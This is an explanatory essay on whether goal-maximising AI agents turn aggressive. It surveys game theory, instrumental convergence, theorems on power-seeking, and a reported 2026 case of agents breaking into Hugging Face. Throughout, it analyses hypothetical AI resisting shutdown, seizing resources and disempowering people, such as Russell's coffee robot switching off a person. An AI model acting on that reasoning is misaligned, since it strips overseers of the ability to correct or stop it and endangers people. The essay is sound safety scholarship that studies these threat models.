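# Whether AI agents that pursue their goals by the best available means will be aggressive toward other agents

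## What counts as aggression, and the basic games

An AI agent is a system that chooses its actions according to how well it expects them to serve its goals. When such agents share a world with people and one another, the action that best serves an agent's goals may hurt others, by taking their resources, switching them off or threatening them. The best action may instead be to trade, cooperate or leave them alone. Researchers in AI safety and in game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) disagree about which to expect. Some infer conflict from goal pursuit alone, while others hold that an AI has no drive to dominate anyone and so no reason to start a fight.

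Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that even without a malicious user, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", as Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. His example, in Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide*, is an AI ordered to cut the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might work out that eliminating humans would be an efficient way to do this. A smarter one might understand that the order was meant to make the world better for people, but Hinton expects that a system much smarter than us would often take control anyway, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

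In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws a similar inference from how algorithms are designed. Some AI methods search for actions that maximise an objective "by any means available". Byrnes expects a superintelligence built on these methods to lie, cheat and steal whenever that helps it achieve its objective, unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. The argument does not cover systems that get their abilities by imitating people, and Byrnes includes today's language models in that group.

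In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun took the opposing view. They argued that intelligence is an ability to pursue goals and does not supply the goals. In our primate ancestors, intelligence went together with dominance because both helped them reproduce, but AI did not go through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. LeCun still holds this view. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he said in an interview (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed test environments that failed to contain them.

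These positions conflict less than they seem to. Zador and LeCun deny that an AI would want dominance for its own sake, but the argument from goals doesn't assume that it would. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that it is enough to show that humans are a liability to attaining an agent's goal, without showing that the agent dislikes them. An agent that breaks into another company's systems while doing what its operators asked looks more like an example of Hinton's worry than evidence against it. In *Godfather of AI*, Egan (2026) reports that the computer scientist Ben Goertzel described the summer's rogue agents similarly, as "amoral" rather than evil and just trying to complete their goals.

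Whether agents will pursue any goal so single-mindedly remains in dispute. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that a person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee does not start by accumulating all the resources in the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals share many instrumental ones, such as survival and resources. It argues that the usefulness of power for many goals does not show that agents will pursue it, because agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest to one. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim but perhaps little predictive use. The person in Mitchell's example has other things to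 care about, but even a single-minded agent would be restrained by the fact that building an empire is a poor way to get a cup of coffee.

### Harm as an end, as a means and as a side effect

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. The best available means is the option with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) model an agent's task this way in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. The values and probabilities are the agent's own, so an agent with false beliefs may attack when attacking is a mistake, or hold back when it would have won.

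A goal does not always determine whether pursuing it does harm. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommender algorithm that scores 1 when a user watches what it offers and 0 otherwise. The user watches anything that matches their taste and anything addictive, so the algorithm always scores 1 with either kind of content and has no reason to prefer one. If one kind were slightly harder to offer, the algorithm would choose the other.

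Harm to another agent can come from hostility, from aggression, or as a side effect. Hostility means wanting another agent to come to harm for its own sake, as when a man beats up someone he hates. From here on, aggression means action that disables, robs or coerces another agent, taken because the actor expects to gain by it. A mugger commits aggression when he uses threats to get the victim's wallet. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The loss of the car is a side effect, because Bob gains nothing from it.

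Ward and colleagues offer a test that separates means from side effects. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome too. If Bob were guaranteed the insurance money, he would no longer want the fire, so he intended to collect the money. If Alice's car were guaranteed to burn whatever he did, he would want the fire as much as before, so burning her car was a side effect. The same test implies that a robot which resists being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends the resistance, just as it intends to get the beans, because both are steps in its plan that it would skip if their results were guaranteed anyway.

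We can tell the mugger from the man with the grudge by asking whether each would still want to do harm if he could get the same gain without it. A mugger who finds the wallet lying on the pavement picks it up and leaves. Hinton's carbon dioxide machine is like the mugger, because it would have no reason to harm people if carbon dioxide levels fell on their own.

Psychologists use the word more widely. *Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002) defines aggression as any behaviour toward another individual with the immediate intent to cause harm, provided that the actor believes it will harm the target and that the target wants to avoid it. Robbery and assault both qualify, though the ultimate goal of robbery is profit and that of assault is harm. Accidents do not qualify. Anderson and Bushman add that motives can be mixed, and that even an angry attack may have a rational purpose, such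 as discouraging further provocation. The narrower sense excludes hostility because there is no puzzle about why an agent that wants harm for its own sake attacks. A mugger, by contrast, wants money, and may choose differently if there is an easier way to get it or if the victim hits back.

### Payoffs, greed and fear

Whether aggression pays depends partly on what the other side does. The simplest model has two players, each of whom chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between cooperating and defecting. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the customary letters for the four payoffs. Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). The game is a social dilemma when:

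- R > P, so that both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
- R > S, so that cooperating together beats cooperating alone;
- 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting or being the victim;
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines greed and fear as differences between payoffs. Greed is what a player gains by defecting, rather than cooperating, against a player who cooperates (T − R). Fear is the same gain against a player who defects (P − S). Both can therefore give a program a reason to defect, even if it has no emotions.

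Defection is also broader than aggression. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and prefers red, while Rose has a red cap and prefers blue. Each can give their cap to the other or keep it, and each would most like to have both caps. Keeping the cap is defection, but it takes nothing from the other person. A social dilemma models aggression only when the defecting move is an attack, a theft or a threat.

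### The three standard games

Three games satisfy the conditions in different ways. The payoffs are the ones that Leibo and colleagues use.

| Game | R (both cooperate) | S (cooperate alone) | T (defect alone) | P (both defect) | Greed, T − R | Fear, P − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 (none) |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 (none) | 1 |

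The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story the mathematician Albert Tucker told to explain a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. A prosecutor questions two prisoners separately and rewards either one for confessing against the other. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both do worse than if they had kept silent. The players need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that players who rationally pursue goals of any kind can end up with less of what they want than if they had not pursued those goals rationally.

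In Chicken, two drivers race toward each other. Swerving is cooperation and driving on is defection. Each driver does best by driving on while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Neither gains by leaving to catch a hare if the other stays, but a hunter who stays after the other leaves goes hungry.

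A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, mutual defection. Chicken has two in which neither player randomizes, and in each of them one player defects and the other gives way. The Stag Hunt also has two such equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2024) calls the Prisoner's Dilemma a strict dilemma because a player always does better by defecting, and calls the other two partial dilemmas because defecting is better only against some of the opponent's choices.

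In the partial dilemmas, then, the best means depends on what an agent believes about the other player. Suppose it thinks the other will cooperate with probability q. Its expected payoffs are:

- Prisoner's Dilemma: 3q for cooperating, 1 + 3q for defecting. Defecting is better by 1 at every q.
- Chicken: 1 + 2q for cooperating, 4q for defecting. Defecting is better when q is above one half.
- Stag Hunt: 4q for cooperating, 1 + 2q for defecting. Defecting is better when q is below one half.

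An agent that is indifferent to the other player's welfare therefore defects in Chicken when it expects the other player to yield, and in the Stag Hunt when it doesn't trust the other player to cooperate. Reassuring the agent that the other player is peaceful makes cooperation more attractive in the Stag Hunt but less attractive in Chicken.

A modest stake in the other player's success can make cooperation the best choice. Willis and colleagues calculate how large that stake must be when each player gives part of its own payoff to the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who keep less than three quarters of their own payoff do best by cooperating, whatever the other does. In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, the limit is two thirds.

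Hostility makes a player less likely to cooperate. Suppose a player subtracts the other's payoff from its own. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating with a player who is certain to cooperate is then worth 4 − 4 = 0, while deserting is worth 3 − 0 = 3. The hostile player defects in all three games, whatever it expects the other to do, whereas a player indifferent to the other's payoff would often cooperate.

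### Constant-sum games and learning agents

If both players are hostile in this way, their payoffs always add up to zero. They are then playing a constant-sum game, in which the total payoff never changes and one player gains only what the other loses. Matching pennies is a standard example. Two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose heads or tails at random with even odds, as *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* explains. No constant-sum game can be a social dilemma of the kind above, because a fixed total would make R equal to P. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two payoffs add up to 6 under mutual cooperation and only 2 under mutual defection, so both players do better if they avoid a fight.

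The analysis so far assumes that players know the payoffs and calculate what to do, but many AI agents learn what to do instead. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation) to collect more reward over time. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values the next step's reward relative to the current one's. At 0.99, Leibo and colleagues' default, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

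Leibo and colleagues extend the social dilemma to such learners in two simulated worlds, Gathering and Wolfpack. In these worlds, cooperation is a property of a whole policy and comes in degrees, and R, P, S and T are the long-run payoffs when one policy is paired with another. Each agent treats the other as part of its environment and does not reason about the other's learning. Learning also need not end in a Nash equilibrium. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that no learning process that meets a few basic conditions is guaranteed to reach one in every game, so a calculated equilibrium may not describe what trained agents do.

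## Why almost any goal gives reasons to gain resources and power

The games above take each player's payoffs as given, but those payoffs depend on the agents' goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that even an agent with a harmless goal may behave harmfully. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Once powerful enough, he argued, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. These actions would serve its goal because it cannot play chess when turned off and can play more with more resources.

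Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People don't normally have an urge to file their tax returns, but most have a reason to, since failing to file causes trouble for almost anything else they want to do.

### The argument step by step

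The argument that Omohundro and Bostrom make can be set out in five steps:

1. An agent ranks its actions only by how well it expects them to serve its goals.
2. Harm to others therefore counts against an action only if the agent's goals include their welfare, or if the harm has consequences that get in the way of its goals.
3. Resources, survival and freedom of action help with almost any goal.
4. So almost any agent has a reason to get them and keep them.
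5. It will do so by whatever means costs it least, as measured by its own goals, and sometimes that means will harm others.

Omohundro supports the first step by arguing that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy. Rivals can also exploit such preferences, so a system that can improve itself has a reason to remove them. Bostrom notes that an agent which doesn't expect to meet an exploiter loses little by being somewhat incoherent, and Tarsney doubts that such arguments show that every capable agent must maximise expected value. The first step is therefore better read as describing the agents in question than as predicting what all AI will be like.

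The second step leaves room for agents that care about others, but Bostrom argues that intelligence alone will not make them care. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational in some deeper sense, but he could still plan very well. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom adds that some combinations of intelligence and goals might be hard to build.

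For the third step, Bostrom lists five things that are useful for a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, having better technology, and having more resources. Resources help because matter and energy can serve almost any purpose once the technology is good enough. Even a goal that sounds modest may not limit how many resources an agent seeks. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them can still use more resources to check its count repeatedly. Each check adds less than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing to get the resources and has no better use for them, it keeps checking.

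All five have exceptions. An agent that starts late may find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach, and Bostrom concedes that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understands. An agent might also change its goals on purpose. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But it also describes an exception, a system with very few resources that accepts payment to take on a marketer's goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

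Whether an agent with these reasons attacks others depends on its circumstances. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine might cooperate with people for years because cooperating yields more digits than fighting. If destroying humanity would then yield more digits, it would change its behaviour at once. Bostrom offers this as a warning against relying on an agent's self-interest for safety, but the same reasoning implies that the agent will stay peaceful for as long as peace is the better means. The argument that nearly every agent has a reason to want resources doesn't show that any agent has a reason to prefer stealing them to buying them.

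### The robot that fetches coffee

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 Facebook discussion of LeCun's essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a machine could attack someone without having an evolved drive to dominate. He described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. However small the chance of a shutdown, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button.

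Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 10 percent chance that the person will switch the robot off. The robot's expected payoff is 0.9 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button.

Zador asked why this would be the best plan. A robot that attacks people risks retaliation, and people might build other robots to protect themselves. A robot powerful enough to have nothing to fear could protect its off switch without killing anyone. Russell answered that he had only stated the best plan for the problem as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid.

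Both are right about their own version of the problem. The following table adds some options to Russell's example, with invented numbers.

| What the robot does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone, with a 10% chance of shutdown | 0.90 |
| Switches the person off, at no cost | 1.00 |
| Switches the person off, with a 15% chance that others then stop the robot | 0.85 |
| Switches the person off, and values the harm at −0.5 | 0.50 |
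| Asks the person to wait, which cuts the chance of shutdown to 2% | 0.98 |

If harming the person has no downside for the robot, it presses the button even though asking politely would work almost as well. If harm lowers its utility by more than 0.02, whether through retaliation or because it cares about the person, asking is better. A good peaceful option greatly reduces how much deterrence or goodwill is needed to protect the person, though some is still needed.

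LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself after it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a task with a clear end, unless the robot keeps checking its work like the paperclip maker. He also thought that people would have to be remarkably stupid to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, and compared the worry to predicting fatal accidents from cars built without brakes. Russell replied that people give machines the wrong objective all the time. Facebook had once maximised clicks and then stopped, which Russell took to show that it had started with the wrong objective and LeCun took to show that people notice and correct such mistakes. But the correction was easy because the software had no way to resist it. Omohundro's chess robot would have a reason to resist and might be able to.

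LeCun also argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones. If they didn't, he suggested, non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate each other. But an animal that lives mostly alone may have little to gain from dominating others, and then the argument from goals also predicts that it won't try. An instrumental goal matters to an agent as much as the final goal that depends on it. It can disappear when circumstances change, as the robot's interest in survival does once the coffee is delivered, but until then it may be very strong.

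LeCun could fairly say at the time that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that finds new strategies for reaching its objective in the real world. That is no longer true, as agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026. His confidence in safeguards is harder to test. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the exchange, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of getting machines' values right, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* concludes that the participants did not significantly change their minds.

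### Why most goals favour the branch with more outcomes

Russell's example has one goal and one environment. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general result about what happens across many goals. A small decision tree, simpler than the one they use, shows the idea.

Suppose an agent must go left or right. If it goes left, it arrives at A and stays there forever. If it goes right, it reaches a fork, from which it can go to either B or C and stay there forever. The agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only its final stop matters. There are six ways to assign any three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, to A, B and C. A gets the highest reward in two of them, and B or C gets it in the other four, so going right is best for four of the six reward functions.

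The proof swaps the rewards of A and B in any reward function that makes going left strictly better, which makes going right strictly better instead. This pairs each reward function that favours left with a different one that favours right, so those favouring left can't outnumber those favouring right. More functions favour right because C gives the agent an additional chance of finding the best reward. If the right branch led to 999 final stops rather than two, A would be the best in only one of every thousand orderings.

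Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense. They take any reward function, consider every way of reassigning its rewards to states, and show that at least as many of these reassignments favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

They also define POWER, a measure of how well an agent could do from a given position on average over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

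Here γ is the discount factor, V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent gets by acting optimally from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it begins. The fraction in front keeps the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In the small tree, let each reward be a random number between 0 and 1. An agent at the fork moves to the better of B and C and collects that reward at every later step, for a discounted total of γ / (1 − γ) times the reward. The fraction cancels this factor, so POWER at the fork is the average of the larger of two random numbers, or 2/3. At A, POWER is the average of just one random number, or 1/2.

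The result matters for AI safety because designers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, like A. An agent that stays on can usually reach many other final states, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. They keep the game's rules but replace its scoring with other reward functions, most of which look nothing like the original. Under most of these reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward still avoids immediate death, because it can reach thousands of outcomes by staying alive.

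The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy. Trained agents rarely do in complex environments.
- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabelled. Irregular randomness in the environment can break this symmetry.
- In the shutdown result, the agent cares only about average reward in the long run.
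- The count gives each reassignment of rewards equal weight, although designers may be much more likely to produce some than others.

Even when all this holds, an agent need not seek POWER at every step. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is suboptimal for most reward functions. POWER depends on a position's average value across goals, so a position that is extremely good for a few goals can have more POWER than one that is better for most goals.

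The theorems also leave out other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they do not prove it. They write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others. In the Pac-Man example, the player only has to avoid the ghosts to survive.

### Power as a wider range of prospects

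Tarsney wanted a result that did not depend on the reward structure of reinforcement learning. His agents move through a decision tree of choices and chance events until they reach a final outcome, and they may value the outcomes in any way. From a given position, each strategy an agent could follow produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent with more power has, in some sense, a wider set of lotteries available.

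To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney imagines choosing them at random. The random process must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no set of preferences, and have zero probability of producing an agent that values every outcome equally. He calls an agent produced this way a random agent. A goal is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves it as to choose the alternative, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, the condition must hold for every random process that meets the requirements above.

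Tarsney compares four definitions of power. In the table, one set of lotteries surrounds another if slightly changing the odds of any lottery in the inner set, in any direction, gives a lottery that is still in the outer set.

| Position X gives more power than position Y if X's lotteries... | As a goal, power in this sense is... |
|---|---|
| include all of Y's and some others | strictly convergent |
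| surround all of Y's | absolutely convergent |
| include a relabelled copy of Y's and some others | only weakly convergent |
| surround a relabelled copy of Y's | strictly convergent |

The first holds because an agent at X can do anything it could have done at Y, so X is never worse, and for some goals one of the extra lotteries is better. If X also lets the agent shift its odds in every direction, any agent that cares about the outcome can do better at X than at Y.

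Relabelling matters because it lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can go up and get a half chance of outcome 1, a third of outcome 2 and a sixth of outcome 3. If it goes down, it can choose between two lotteries, both of which favour outcome 2 over outcome 1. Going down gives it more choice, but an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and a random agent is equally likely to prefer either. The extra lottery doesn't make going down more likely, because it favours outcome 2 over outcome 1 as the other one does.

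These definitions are close to common sense, so the results may seem to add little. Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, remarked that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, it is trivially useful. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what agents will give up. If a position surrounds the alternative, any agent that cares about the outcome will accept some small risk of a bad result to reach it. His definitions also cover more familiar goals, such as survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes an option, because an agent can ignore what it learns. Money and computing power come close to improving an agent's odds whatever it wants, though Tarsney admits that this requires much idealisation.

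But real choices usually involve trade-offs. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose. His proof compares two positions, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a quarter, leaving each of the rest with a probability of one twelfth.

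An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the position that lets it rule out the bad one, because the other position leaves a one-in-twelve chance that it happens. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the position that lets it raise that outcome's probability to a quarter, because the other offers only a ninth. Neither position gives more power to both agents, so predicting which one an agent will choose requires knowing something about its goals. Tarsney expects this problem to arise less often when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since that would let it secure almost any outcome.

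### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad objects that agents may not pursue power even where it is useful. His objection depends on separating three claims that are easy to confuse. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would make many agents more likely to achieve their goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom uses the word "implying" to move from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit.

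Thorstad gives himself as a counterexample. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. This is a good objection to inferring robbery from the usefulness of money alone. It doesn't refute the five-step argument, because under its second step harm counts when an agent's goals include the welfare of others. Thorstad is choosing the best means to everything he values. He denies, though, that AI agents will value little besides power and the goals it serves.

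Critics of AI often answer that we don't know how to give machines exactly the goals we want. Thorstad accepts this but thinks it isn't enough to show that the machines would be dangerous. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea has the wrong goals but is hardly a threat. To be dangerous, it would need to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed that harm. As evidence that this isn't the natural result of training, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every human tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, a scenario he took from Russell. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise an unacceptable means, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do when pursuing a real objective, because that depends on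 the goals it acquired in training.

Thorstad also argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues does not show that agents would try to take over. An agent can avoid shutdown without trying to take over anything, and an agent that puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals may be aiming to save the whales. His other two objections are to the counting.

One thought experiment replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, doing only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of every other branch, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad argues that if agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If instead a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and treat them as one,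 then counting states was never a good guide to what agents do. The second answer is more plausible, and it is a serious problem for using the theorem to forecast what agents will do, because the count depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

Thorstad's other example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these values gives a person who would rob her, but that doesn't show he could easily have been that person. Listing more crimes he could commit, such as blackmail and murder, adds many more ways to reassign the values so that he would prefer a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. An agent acts on the values it has, so counting other possible values is informative only if the process that produced the agent could easily have given it those values instead.

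Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this when they note that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice. Tarsney would reply that random goals represent what we should expect when we know nothing about an agent, and that he never claimed real agents' goals are close to random. He adds that the exact odds may not matter much, because a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a fair point about how much caution is appropriate, but it does not show that the chance is 50 percent.

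Gallow raises a different doubt in *Instrumental Divergence*. He also starts from an agent with randomly chosen desires, and finds that rationality biases it toward keeping those desires and toward choices that leave less to chance. The second bias can work against gaining power. As Gallow explains in a comment on the work, an early action that opens up more choices later belongs to more of the possible plans, which makes the agent somewhat more likely to take it. But these plans are also less predictable, which makes the agent somewhat less likely to take it. Someone who puts their savings into a new company may have many more choices in ten years than someone who buys government bonds, but they know much less about where they will end up. Gallow says he has no idea which of these two effects will be stronger in a particular decision.

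Tarsney's strongest result does not conflict with this, because an agent in a position that surrounds another can still choose the safer odds. Gallow's doubt applies to the more common case in which gaining power means giving something up. Thorstad reports a further argument of Gallow's, that disempowering humans might leave an agent with fewer options because it would have fewer agents to interact with. Before getting rid of people, an agent would have to weigh whatever it could gain by taking what they have against losing any chance to trade with them, learn from them or get them to work for it.

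## When one agent's power comes at another's expense

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. Someone who learns to read, for example, can achieve more of whatever they want without reducing what others can achieve. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad criticises the argument that agents with many different goals will seek power, "thereby disempowering humanity", as he summarises it. That argument needs a separate reason to think that the agents' seeking power would disempower humanity.

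Tarsney defines power so that an agent has more of it when it has a wider range of prospects to choose from. He points out that power in this sense is not inherently rivalrous, meaning that one agent can have more without leaving another with less. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, because each could get any pizza just by asking.

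They have this power only as long as the others don't use theirs. If two of them insisted on different toppings, at most one would get their way. Tarsney thinks that among agents that want different things and won't defer to each other, power must be at least partly rivalrous, since one agent can get the outcome it wants only if the others can't prevent it. He calls for formal work on when this gives agents a reason to disempower others, which a few researchers had already begun.

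### POWER in games

Turner and colleagues defined POWER for a single agent. In 2021, Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the definition to several players, with Turner as mentor. The difficulty is that how well you can do depends on what everyone else does. If you are working on a project with a team, you can achieve almost anything when your teammates carry out your every wish, and very little when they spend the meeting breaking your laptop. Turner had first thought of measuring an agent's power by what it could achieve against everyone else's best efforts to stop it, but decided that this wasn't quite right. The new definition takes the others' strategies as given, whatever they are:

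POWER of a player = average, over the goals it might have, of the best expected payoff it could get if the others kept their present strategies

Each player starts with a randomly assigned goal. The players know how likely each combination of goals is, but they don't see one another's goals. A player's POWER doesn't depend on its own strategy, because POWER measures what the player could achieve, which may be more than it does achieve.

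Stavrianos proved that in a constant-sum game, where the payoffs always add up to c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A player's POWER is what it would get from its best reply to the others' strategies, so it can't be lower than what the player gets from the strategy it actually uses. Total POWER therefore can't be lower than the total the players actually get, which is c. The two totals are equal only if every player is already making its best reply whatever its goal, which is what a Nash equilibrium means here. Any excess over c is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best reply.

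In matching pennies, for example, Alice wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they don't. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, so the payoffs sum to 0 and c is 0. Each player has only one possible goal, so no averaging over goals is needed.

| How they play | Alice's POWER | Bob's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both show heads three times in four | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
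| Alice always shows heads, Bob chooses at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both choose at random (the equilibrium) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both always show heads, Alice wins every round and can't do better. Bob loses every round, but he could win 1 by switching to tails. Each has a POWER of 1, but they can't both win, so adding the two counts the same prize twice. When both choose at random, each can expect to break even, and neither can change that by switching.

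Better play makes POWER scarcer because it leaves the other players fewer mistakes to exploit. Between the third row and the fourth, Alice stops always showing heads, and Bob's POWER falls from 1 to 0. Her own POWER doesn't change, because it depends only on how Bob plays. Similarly, two beginners at chess both have the power to win, because perfect play would beat either of them, and each loses that power as the other improves. Stavrianos takes this to suggest that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, which would fit an earlier conjecture that agents don't fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced.

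Total POWER can fall without one agent taking power from another. Alice gained no POWER when Bob lost his. To find a true transfer, we have to compare two constant-sum games with the same total, both played at equilibrium. If there are two players and one has more POWER in the second game than in the first, the other player must have less.

One reader objected that the theorem only formalizes what everyone knew, since playing better at a constant-sum game obviously leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that instrumental convergence had also seemed obvious before anyone proved theorems about it. He was excited that he could use the notion of POWER from the single-agent results to prove that one agent's gain is another's loss. The details had not been obvious to him either, as he had expected total POWER to stay constant however the players played.

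Another reader was troubled that total POWER in a constant-sum game is greatest when everyone plays badly, even though the total payoff is the same however they play. The reader suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner answered that this would make a quantity look constant when it isn't, and that our intuitions about power are wrong here. Both positions are reasonable, but a high POWER can be worthless if nobody can use it without others using theirs, as with the friends and the pizza.

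### Games that are not constant-sum

A much more serious limit is that the theorem covers only players whose interests are completely opposed. This can be true of hostile players, but it isn't necessarily true of an AI that merely has different goals from ours.

In the Stag Hunt, with the payoffs used earlier, a player can get 4 if its partner cooperates and at most 1 if its partner deserts. Total POWER is 8 in the equilibrium where both cooperate and 2 in the one where both desert. Perfect play does not make POWER scarce here. Each hunter has the most POWER when the other cooperates, so a hunter who wants POWER has a reason to keep its partner able and willing to hunt.

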